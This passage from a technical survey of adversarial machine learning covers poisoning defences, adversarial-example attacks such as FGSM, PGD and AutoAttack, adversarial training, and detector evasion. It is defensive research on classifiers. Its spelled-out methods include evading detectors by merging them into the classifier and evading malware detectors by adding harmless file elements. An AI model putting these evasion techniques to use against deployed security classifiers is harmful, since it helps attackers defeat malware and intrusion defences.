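- The fourth flags a sample if the most common label among its neighbours changes when the neighbourhood doubles in size.

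The first two made no mistakes on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The fourth found at least 98% of the fabricated samples, but 38% to 45% of the samples it flagged were clean.

The conditions were very favourable to the defender. Each task had only two classes, the attacker had a 20% budget, and Gulciftci and Gursoy chose each detector's settings to maximise its accuracy. A real defender doesn't know which samples are fabricated, so can't tune a threshold like this. The first detector uses the nearest tenth of the dataset to each sample, and it would probably also struggle against a 1% budget because most of those neighbours would be clean. They didn't test an attacker who spreads the samples out to avoid detection.

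### Trusted samples and the people who check them

A set of samples known to be clean would give a defender a fixed centre for a filter and a way to tune it. It would also allow the defender to use Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), a defence from 2008. RONI trains a model on the trusted samples alone, retrains it with one candidate added, and rejects the candidate if the model gets noticeably worse. This assumes that each fabricated sample does noticeable harm by itself. In the spam example, one email at 5 moves the threshold from 5 to only about 5.015, which may not change how any trusted email is classified. Targeted poisoning is even harder to catch this way, because the input it affects probably isn't in the trusted set.

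The defender also needs a source of trusted samples. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested whether people could pick them out. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of each set, using a different attack for each. They hired 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies and assigned three annotators to each set. The annotators saw each image with its label and decided whether it was clean.

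When the attack altered only the image and left a correct label, the annotators missed over 86% of the fabricated images. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would have missed about 90%. The 86% figure comes from the five attacks of this type, some of them clean-label backdoors, which fifteen of the 48 annotators inspected. When the attack changed the label, annotators missed only about 8% of images with just the label changed and 11% of those with both the image and the label changed. They also wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and people might do better with larger ones, which Zeng and colleagues didn't test.

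Automated selection was no more reliable. In a feature collision attack, images chosen at random from the attacked class would have been 90% clean. Choosing the images closest to the class mean also gave 90%, a spectral filter gave 87%, and the best of five methods reached 92.4%.

Zeng and colleagues then measured how a few bad samples in a trusted set affect defences that rely on it. MNTD tries to tell poisoned models from clean ones, and its score is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

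| Defence | Measure | With a clean trusted set | With a contaminated one | Bad samples in the trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Backdoored images found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 of 100 |
| MNTD | Separation of poisoned and clean models | 99.92% | 62.78% | 10 of 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse | Backdoor success rate | 18.83% | 62.67% | 30 of 1,000 |
| I-BAU | Backdoor success rate | 12.58% | 81.82% | 8 of 1,000 |
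| MW-Net | Accuracy after random label flips | 91.18% | 81.84% | 20 of 100 |

Zeng and colleagues summarise their results as a dramatic decline with less than 1% contamination. Their figures roughly support this for three of the five defences, but contamination was 3% for Neural Cleanse and 20% for MW-Net. MW-Net, which learns how much weight to give each training sample, is also the only one of the five that they tested against poisoning without a trigger. Accuracy without MW-Net was 69.99%, so the defence kept more than half of its benefit even when a fifth of the trusted set was wrong. The results therefore show clearly that a slightly contaminated trusted set is dangerous for backdoor defences, but they show this less clearly for defences against triggerless poisoning.

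Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, looks for a small clean subset to use as the trusted set. It searches for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Fabricated samples follow a different pattern from clean ones, so they should collect in the second part. The method only has to find enough clean samples, not every fabricated one. Zeng and colleagues report selections that were 100% clean under a wide range of attacks.

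### SAGE

Most defences with a trusted set use only clean samples. An investigation that can verify clean samples might also confirm that others are fabricated, and Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) showed in *SAGE* that two confirmed fabricated samples can be very useful. Their default verified set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two fabricated ones.

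Training a detector on 22 images would lead to severe overfitting, so SAGE trains only a feature extractor, on a separate dataset called CIFAR-100. During this training, the network has to predict the labels of some images from those of similar images, and so learns to put images of the same class close together. The defender then freezes it and compares each unverified image $i$ with every verified image $j$. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of their features, and let $g_j$ be 1 if image $j$ is fabricated and 0 if it is clean. The score is a weighted vote:

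$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}.$$

SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. The number $\tau$, learned along with the extractor, controls how much the most similar images dominate the score. An image equally similar to all 22 images, 2 fabricated and 20 clean, scores 2/22, or 0.09. If an image has similarity $a$ to both fabricated images and $b$ to all the clean ones, SAGE removes it when $a - b \ge \ln(10)/\tau$. With $\tau = 13$, one of the values that Han and colleagues report, $a - b$ must be at least 0.18.

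In tests on CIFAR-10, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 fabricated images per dataset in every setting. The tests covered feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching attacks, with pixel perturbation limits of 8, 16 and 22. SAGE removed between 769 and 995 images in total, under 2% of the training data, but 35% to 51% of those were clean. The attacks' success rates fell to 0% for feature collision and bullseye polytope, and to at most 5% for gradient matching. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so 5% is a single success, and a result of 0% doesn't rule out a true rate of around 14%.

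The table compares SAGE with other defences against gradient matching at a pixel limit of 16. EPIC groups samples by their gradients during training and drops the isolated ones. Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift to remove the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, which isn't its intended use.

| Defence | Fabricated images found, of 500 | Images removed | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
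| None | – | – | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift ranking | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE is clearly the best at finding fabricated images. The last two columns are harder to interpret. Deep k-NN left 461 of the 500 fabricated images in the data, yet the attack's success rate still fell from 95% to 10%. Accuracy also fell by almost five points, although Deep k-NN removed less than half a per cent of the training set. Filtering alone seems unlikely to explain either change. The models trained after filtering may have differed from the undefended ones in some other way that also weakened the attack. Retraining on data with a few hundred random images removed would show how much of the improvement comes from the filters. Until then, the counts of images found are better evidence for SAGE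 than the success rates.

Results were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where Han and colleagues tested only bullseye polytope. SAGE found 126 of 250 fabricated images, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10% (six successes to two). The choice of verified images also mattered. When the verified clean images were chosen at random instead of two from each class, SAGE needed about five verified fabricated images to find a comparable number of fabricated images, and it removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images.

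The hardest requirement to meet in practice is finding the first two fabricated images. If 1% of a dataset is fabricated and reviewers catch 14% of the fabricated images, as the annotators did in Zeng and colleagues' study, they would have to check about 1,400 images to find two, and they would wrongly flag about 130 clean ones. Han and colleagues assume a forensic expert whose verdicts are correct, and they didn't test what happens when a fabricated image gets into the clean part of the verified set. SAGE is therefore most useful to a defender who already has good evidence of an attack.

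SAGE also hasn't been tested against an adaptive attacker. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker usually won't know the extractor's parameters or which images the defender will verify. But the method depends on fabricated images resembling one another, and an attacker could make them more varied without that information. This might make each image less effective, and the researchers leave measuring that trade-off to future work.

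### Limiting the influence of a few samples

A defender can reduce every sample's influence on training without identifying the fabricated ones. In the spam example, they could replace the benign mean with the median. Ten fabricated emails would then move the centre only from the 50th to about the 55th percentile of the clean scores, and emails scoring 20 would move it no further than emails scoring 10.

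Noisy-gradient training applies a similar limit to neural networks. At each step, the developer shortens any sample's gradient that exceeds a length $C$, then adds random noise to the total. For a batch of $B$ samples with gradients $g_i$, the step uses

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \text{noise}\right).$$

The method assumes that an attack depends on a few samples with unusually strong gradients, or on small effects that noise can hide. Gradient matching may be a difficult case because it uses hundreds of images whose gradients point in a useful direction but need not be large. The noise also makes rare clean samples harder to learn from, which tends to lower accuracy.

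Strong augmentation alters the training images at random, for example by cropping them, blanking out patches or blending two images. It relies on these changes destroying the attacker's small pixel alterations before they destroy what the picture shows. Ordinary flips and crops greatly weakened some older attacks, but the gradient matching attack succeeds when the attacker prepares for them, so a test of augmentation should include an attacker who expects it.

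Regularisation penalises large parameters. In Koh and colleagues' tests, increasing it generally made the attacks do more damage when the defender used the sphere filter, even though it might seem to limit the effect of any one sample. They argue that a heavily regularised model can't fit both a small group of fabricated samples and the clean data, so it makes more errors on the clean data.

### Repairing a model after training

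A defender who identifies every fabricated sample only after training can delete the samples and retrain the model from scratch. This removes their influence completely, but it takes a lot of compute for a large model. Machine unlearning methods are designed to get nearly the same result by adjusting the existing model.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under the best possible conditions, giving each a complete list of the fabricated samples. The attacks included gradient matching and gradient cancelling on image classifiers. None of the methods undid all the attacks, even with a fairly large computing budget, and how well each worked depended on the attack and the task.

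Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a test for traces of deleted samples that don't affect accuracy. They added random noise $\xi$ of size $\varepsilon$ to some training images, kept a record of it, and later calculated

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the original image's pixels. For a model that never trained on the noisy images, the values of $I$ average about zero. If the average is still above zero after unlearning, the model has kept some trace of them. The test needs only one training run, whereas many older tests need hundreds.

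Flipped labels have also proved hard to unlearn. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) tested unlearning on a model trained with labels swapped between pairs of classes, such as cats and trucks. Unlearning reduced the damage, but no method removed it completely. *MUBox* (2025) compared methods on a CIFAR-10 model trained with 2,500 or 5,000 flipped labels. The method that best balanced forgetting and accuracy pushes many parameters towards zero. Another could no longer maintain accuracy with 5,000 flipped labels.

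In practice, a defender rarely has a full list of the manipulated samples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which the attacker manipulated 1% of the training data and the defender identified 80% of the manipulated samples. Even retraining from scratch without those identified samples failed to remove the harm. In SAGE's Tiny ImageNet result, the attack's success dropped after about half of the fabricated images were removed. This suggests that some attacks are less persistent, though the result rests on only 20 trials.

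## Experiments on adversarial examples and adversarial training

Removing every fabricated sample from the training data doesn't protect a classifier from an attacker who alters inputs after deployment. Small changes to many features can add up to cause an error. Suppose a classifier computes a score from 1,000 features, each with a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker raises every feature with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every feature with a negative weight by 0.01, the score rises by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.03. This is why a classifier can handle random noise well and still fail on a deliberate change of the same size.

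### Computing an adversarial example

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but for very small changes its gradient does the same job. The attacker calculates how the loss responds to each pixel value, with the parameters held fixed. The fast gradient sign method then takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

Every pixel value moves by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear score, no attack within the budget can do better. In a network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient each time:

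$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_S\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_S$ moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest edge. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel value of 100 has to stay between 92 and 108, so a step that would take it to 109 stops at 108. The attack usually starts from a random point within the range.

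PGD's success depends on the number of steps, their size and the choice of loss, and a researcher who chooses these badly will overestimate a defence. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack, a test with no parameters to tune, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different losses, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that changes the model's prediction, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. A model counts as robust on an image only if it withstands all four attacks.

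Croce and Hein give two reasons for mixing attacks. Some classifiers defeat one attack almost completely but remain vulnerable to at least one of the others. Two attacks with similar success rates may also succeed on different images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that a robust ResNet-101 classified 46.5% of images correctly under 100 steps of PGD but only 42.2% under AutoAttack.

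AutoAttack became the standard test because it takes a manageable amount of computation, everyone runs it with the same settings, and the public leaderboard RobustBench adopted it. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation when classifying an input. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that adaptive attacks often break such defences and that testing them properly takes more care and computation.

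"Ensemble everything everywhere" is a defence that combines a network's internal features at several noisy image resolutions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that its randomness and averaging hid useful gradients from standard attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Their adaptive attacks cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. An earlier version of their evaluation had a bug that allowed image changes ten times larger than the intended limit.

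Even the choice of software library can affect how well an attack works. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attack implementations by how close each came to the best result that any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, one of AutoAttack's PGD variants scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. A developer who used the second library could easily conclude that a weak model was robust.

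### Attacks without access to the model

The simplest transfer attack runs PGD on the substitute model. The resulting examples tend to fit the substitute too closely, so newer methods average over earlier steps, shift or resize the image at random before each gradient, or attack several slightly different substitutes. Query attacks need no substitute. Square Attack, for example, changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if the target's output moves towards an error. Hybrid attacks use both substitutes and queries. BASES attacks a group of substitutes and uses the target's outputs to adjust the weight of each one. TREMBA trains a generator of image changes on the substitutes, then queries the target to search among the generator's outputs.

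Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, observed that researchers had mostly tested these attacks on undefended models. They ran 13 of them on 5,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255. The table gives percentage success rates for three of the strongest, with AutoAttack for comparison. Swin-L is a transformer with almost eight times as many parameters as ResNet50.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet50 | Adversarially trained ResNet50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
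|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA (hybrid) | 89.6 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| BASES (hybrid) | 81.1 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Square (queries only) | 79.0 | 16.1 | 8.7 |
| AutoAttack (white-box) | not given | 43.8 | 26.0 |

Adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples, stopped nearly all the attacks that relied on substitutes, but the substitutes in these tests were ordinary models. When Djilani and colleagues gave the attacker adversarially trained substitutes, BASES succeeded against Swin-L 12.55% of the time instead of 1.26%. Against the ordinary ResNet50, the same change lowered its success rate from 81% to 18%. The attacker therefore benefits from knowing, or guessing, whether the target has had adversarial training, and can download suitable substitutes from the same leaderboard that defenders use.

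One defence, which blends a robust model with an ordinary one, ranks too highly under AutoAttack for this setting. It came second among the nine defended models, but several transfer attacks worked better on it than on much older adversarially trained models, probably because its ordinary half resembles the attacker's substitute models.

### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss on each sample with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

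$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i).$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on its results. For a linear score with $y$ equal to +1 or −1, the inner problem has an exact solution, in which the attacker lowers the margin $y(w^\top x+b)$ by $\varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|$. This is 1 in the example above, so an input with a margin of 0.8 ends up with a margin of −0.2 and is misclassified.

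Suppose a feature averages $+m$ in one class and $-m$ in the other. By the same formula, a weight of size $|w|$ adds $|w|m$ to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract $|w|\varepsilon$, so the feature is worth using only if $m$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. In a simple case of the conflict between accuracy and robustness, a thousand features with $m = 0.005$ could together make an accurate classifier, but adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would push all their weights towards zero.

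For a network, the developer has to approximate the inner maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical recipe for CIFAR-10. Each training step takes a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images and moves each one to a random point within 8/255 of the original. It then runs ten steps of PGD, each of size 2/255, against the current parameters. Eight such steps can move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other, so the attack can recover from a bad starting point. One ordinary gradient step then updates the parameters to lower a loss called TRADES, which combines the error on the unaltered images with a penalty for giving different outputs on the altered ones. Because the update changes the model, the altered images can't be reused, and the next batch needs a new attack.

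Using ten attack steps makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as usual. Faster methods use one attack step, but they can suddenly fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the one-step attack but loses nearly all its robustness to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed, and a ResNet-18 reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Only a multi-step method did better in the same comparison, and it took several times as much computation.

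### Larger models, synthetic images and compute

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. Much of the later improvement came from synthetic training images. Adversarially trained models overfit badly, and after a while their robustness on test images drops even as the training loss keeps falling. CIFAR-10 is a small dataset, but a diffusion model, a type of image generator, can learn from its training images and produce millions more.

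Huang and colleagues collected results that show the progression. In the table, WideResNets are convolutional networks, with depth and width given after the name, and ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer. All the models were trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The last column shows results under a different budget, discussed below. Accuracies are percentages.

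| Model | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.62 | 55.27 | 62.28 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.43 | 63.96 | 66.72 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 | 67.31 | 70.25 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 | 69.78 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35 | 71.31 | 72.00 |
| ViT-B/2, aligned with a diffusion model | 50 million | 95.13 | 72.03 | 73.68 |

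The rows differ in training time as well as data, so they don't isolate the effect of the images. Even so, robust accuracy rose by almost nine points with the first million images, on a smaller network, and clean accuracy rose too.

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. They trained eight models with between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, using seven levels of image quality, and fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic images, one formula is

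$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $E$ the loss that remains however large both become. The fits implied that model and dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are good, and that the previous best model was too large for its data. To test this, the researchers spent the same computation on a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million. It scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. Their largest run used 300 million synthetic images and reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

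The same formulas predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level by scaling alone would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times the computation of the study's best run.

To find out why a limit might exist, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the altered images. They judged 727 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, for instance because a horse now looked like another animal. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy under this attack would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

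Three researchers from the same team are a very small sample, and the estimate of 90.46% favours people because it assumes they would make no mistakes on the 7,371 images they didn't see. The attack was also aimed at the model rather than at them. Still, the study shows convincingly that 8/255 is too large a budget for some 32-pixel pictures, and that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark. Most of the model's errors were still real mistakes, since 1,902 of the 2,629 images remained valid.

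### The best current scores

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench also lists a lower "best known" robust accuracy of 73.10% for MeanSparse, because a stronger attack has since succeeded on more images. That is lower than the 73.71% for Bartoldson and colleagues' model, from which MeanSparse was built.

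*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds an operation to a finished robust model that removes small variations in its internal features. The operation also blocks the gradients that pass through those features, so the stronger attack uses a smooth approximation when it calculates gradients. Part of the improvement survived the paper's own adaptive tests on a smaller model, but apparently none survives on the leading models. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench lists a fall in robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below the 42.67% that the underlying model scored without the operation.

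Huang and colleagues' transformer, in the last row of the table above, is probably the best recent alternative. Its robust accuracy of 72.03% is 1.7 points below the leader's, but its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher and it needed a sixth as many synthetic images. It was trained to make its internal features resemble those of a diffusion model, which are already somewhat resistant to small changes. The diffusion model isn't needed after training, so it doesn't slow classification.

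*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63% on CIFAR-10, for a randomised model that never trained on adversarial examples. The test used AutoAttack's version for randomised models, with gradients averaged over 20 runs. This is a serious test, but the attack wasn't designed for this model, and "ensemble everything everywhere" also looked robust until someone designed an attack for it. Until this model has been tested against an attack of its own, 73.71% is the safer figure to quote for CIFAR-10.

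On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation budget is 4/255, Reznik and colleagues report 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained Swin-L. They tested on 1,000 images, so the robust figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Djilani and colleagues list 59.56% for the same architecture and training method. Bunzel ranks a MeanSparse version of Swin-L first, at 62.12%, but the corrections on the CIFAR datasets cast doubt on that figure.

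### What robustness costs in accuracy

Papers on robust models usually compare them with other robust models, so readers don't learn how much accuracy a developer loses by choosing a robust model over an ordinary one. Bunzel calculated this loss for 186 models in RobustBench. The table gives their mean clean accuracy and the difference, in percentage points, from two kinds of ordinary model.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same architecture |
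|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The gap to the best ordinary model is larger because that model may have a better design, more parameters and far more training data. This gap measures what a company loses if it could otherwise deploy the best classifier available. Comparison with an ordinary model of the same architecture comes closer to measuring the effect of adversarial training.

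Even the second comparison is imprecise. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary version of the same network and used a related one instead. With only exact matches, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 17.5 points to 14.0, while the two CIFAR-10 gaps grow slightly. Many robust models also trained on millions of synthetic images, which the ordinary versions didn't have. If those images would also help an ordinary model, the matched gap understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

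The averages include models from as early as 2018, so they overstate how much accuracy a developer would lose today. The ten most robust models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 trail the best ordinary model by an average of 5.85 points on unaltered images. The difference in errors is still large, since the best ordinary model gets 0.5% of these images wrong and the leading robust model gets 6.3% wrong, over twelve times as many.

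Whether this is worth it depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary model classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly and no attacked ones, while the robust model manages 93.68% and 73.71%. If $p$ is the share of inputs that attackers have altered, the robust model makes fewer errors overall when

$$73.71\,p > (99.5-93.68)(1-p), \quad\text{so when}\quad p > 7.3\%.$$

Few image classifiers face that many attacks. A malware detector might, and a missed attack may do much more harm than a false alarm, which would lower the threshold. The calculation also assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Against an attacker without that knowledge, the robust model would do better than 73.71%, but the ordinary model would also classify some of the adversarial examples correctly.

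### Changes outside the training budget

Adversarial training trains a model to resist changes within a chosen budget, but an attacker can make changes outside it. For example, a model might be trained against changes of up to 8/255 per value, while the attacker limits the total length of the change, its $\ell_2$ norm, to 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the attacker can change all of them by about 2/255, which is well within the training budget, or a single one by 127/255, which is far outside it.

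In Huang and colleagues' results, models trained only on the 8/255 budget kept much of their robustness under the $\ell_2$ attack, classifying between 62% and 74% of images correctly. But gains on one budget didn't always carry over to the other. The WideResNet-70-16 with 50 million synthetic images was 3.4 points more accurate at 8/255 than the model with 20 million, but half a point less accurate under the $\ell_2$ attack. For comparison, Bunzel lists 87.28% for the best model trained for the $\ell_2$ budget, although this is another MeanSparse model and may be an overestimate.

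Developers can train against several norms at once. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tests one such model, trained against a combination of three norms. Each added norm makes the inner maximisation harder, and many changes to an input fall outside any small norm bound.

Patches and rotations are two common attacks that can change some pixels by large amounts. A five-by-five patch covers only 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but the attacker can give its pixels any colour. A slight rotation shifts every edge in the picture, so a pixel on the border between black and white may change by the full 255. A person still sees the same object in both cases. In principle, the developer can include such changes in the min-max problem by letting the inner attack choose an angle or a patch. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained only on small pixel changes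 to resist them.

Training on one kind of image change often does little for another, even when the changes aren't designed to cause errors. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), training transformers on blurred images improved their accuracy on new blurred images but hardly changed it on noisy ones, and training on noise did almost nothing for blur. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that adversarial fine-tuning made ResNet50 models more robust to changes in an image's structure but not in its colours. Across the models in that study, a tenfold increase in training data lowered attack success by about 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size by about 13.4%.

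Reznik and colleagues tested robust ImageNet models on images generated without a starting photograph. They used an image generator to search for pictures that one robust model confidently put in one class and a second robust model confidently put in another. They made 1,008 such pictures from pairs of four models, and 60 people then chose between the two classes. The people mostly agreed with one another, and the majority's choice predicted an individual's answer about 86% of the time. Each of the four models matched people's answers in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases.

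Those last figures show only that none of the four models was clearly closer to people than the others. On every picture the two models disagree and the person has to side with one of them, so the average over the four models is 50% by design. A second test is better evidence. Seventeen other robust models, which had no part in making the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These models can withstand small changes to photographs and still draw the line between, say, a lion and a golden retriever in a different place from people.

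### Tabular data and malware

Norm budgets make even less sense for tables of mixed data, such as records of network connections. A classifier usually receives a category as a row of zeros with a single 1. If the categories are the network protocols TCP, UDP and ICMP, a TCP connection is (1, 0, 0) and a UDP connection is (0, 1, 0). Switching from TCP to UDP changes two values by 1, which exceeds any small budget. Changing the TCP row to (0.97, 0.03, 0) stays within the same budget, but the result doesn't describe any connection. A test based on norms can therefore count impossible attacks and miss possible ones.

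Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, built a testing tool called AURORA to deal with this. It runs attacks both with and without constraints. In the constrained versions, a repair step follows each change: it rounds numbers that have to be whole and keeps only the highest value in each category. The tool also gives less weight to successful attacks that end up far from the original record. The distance it allows before reducing the weight is

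$$T = 2C + \sum_j |\mathrm{median}(X_j)|,$$

where $C$ is the number of categories and $X_j$ contains the clean values of numerical feature $j$. The 2 is there because switching a category changes two values. An attack that exceeds $T$ by half of $T$ gets a weight of 0.55, and one that exceeds it by the whole of $T$ gets 0.1. Invalid categories add a further penalty to attacks beyond the threshold.

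This improves on counting every altered record equally, but distance is a doubtful measure of realism. A numerical feature that is zero in most records has a median of zero and adds nothing to the allowance, however much it normally varies. The listed tests for invalid records also check only categories, so they wouldn't catch a connection whose total size is smaller than the sum of its packets.

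The bigger difficulty is that a large change may be feasible. Malware writers don't need the altered file to resemble the original, only to do the same damage. They can often add material that the program never uses, while removing anything risks breaking it. The earlier linear score with 1,000 features can illustrate this if each feature now records whether a file contains a certain element. Half the weights are 0.1, for elements typical of malware, and half are −0.1, for elements typical of harmless software. An attacker who can only add elements has no use for the first half. But adding ten harmless elements lowers the score by 1, as much as changing all 1,000 features by 0.01 did before. A penalty on distance would discount this attack if it needed many additions, even though each one may take the attacker almost no effort.

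Adversarial training can still work on program files if the inner attack searches only among changes that the attacker could make. The search is harder because a file either contains an element or doesn't, so PGD's small steps don't correspond to real files. The developer also has to know which changes preserve the program's function. If the developer leaves out a change that an attacker can make, the model gets no training against it and the measured robust accuracy will be too high.

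## Experiments on detecting and cleaning adversarial examples

Adversarial training produces a new model, which is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Many researchers have instead left the classifier unchanged and tried to build a defence around it. A detector checks each input and rejects any that look adversarial. Purification alters each input before classification to try to remove the attacker's change. Stateful detection looks for the long series of similar queries that a black-box attacker sends. The reported results for these defences have often been near-perfect at first, then much worse once someone designed an attack for the specific defence.

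### What detectors look for

Some detectors use the classifier's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. If an attacker alters a photo of a cat so that the classifier labels it a dog, the activations may still differ from those produced by real photos of dogs. The developer can train a second network to spot the difference, or measure how close the activations are to those produced by dog images in the training set.

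Other detectors run the classifier several times on the same image, with small changes, and compare the predictions. The developer might blur the image slightly or switch off random parts of the network on each run (dropout). Most clean images lie well inside their class's region, so the predictions agree. An adversarial example that has only just crossed the decision boundary may fall back into the correct class on some runs, and the detector flags the disagreement.

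An attacker who knows about the detector can treat it as one more thing to fool. Against the comparison method, they push the example further past the boundary until the altered versions get the same wrong answer. Against a detector network, they can merge the two networks into one. Let $Z_i(x)$ be the classifier's score for class $i$ out of $N$ classes, and let $D(x)$ be the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the input. The attacker adds an imaginary class with the score

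$$Z_{N+1}(x) = (D(x)+1)\,\max_{i\le N} Z_i(x).$$

If the highest ordinary score is 8 and the detector's score is 0.5, the imaginary class scores 12 and becomes the merged classifier's output. If the detector's score is −0.5, the imaginary class scores only 4, so the output is the ordinary class that scored 8. Any ordinary attack that makes the merged classifier output a particular wrong class therefore also evades the detector.

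### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used this construction and others like it against ten detectors from seven papers. Their attack searches for the smallest change to an image, measured by $\ell_2$ norm, that makes the classifier assign it to a chosen wrong class. They ran the attack first without accounting for the detector, then with full knowledge of it.

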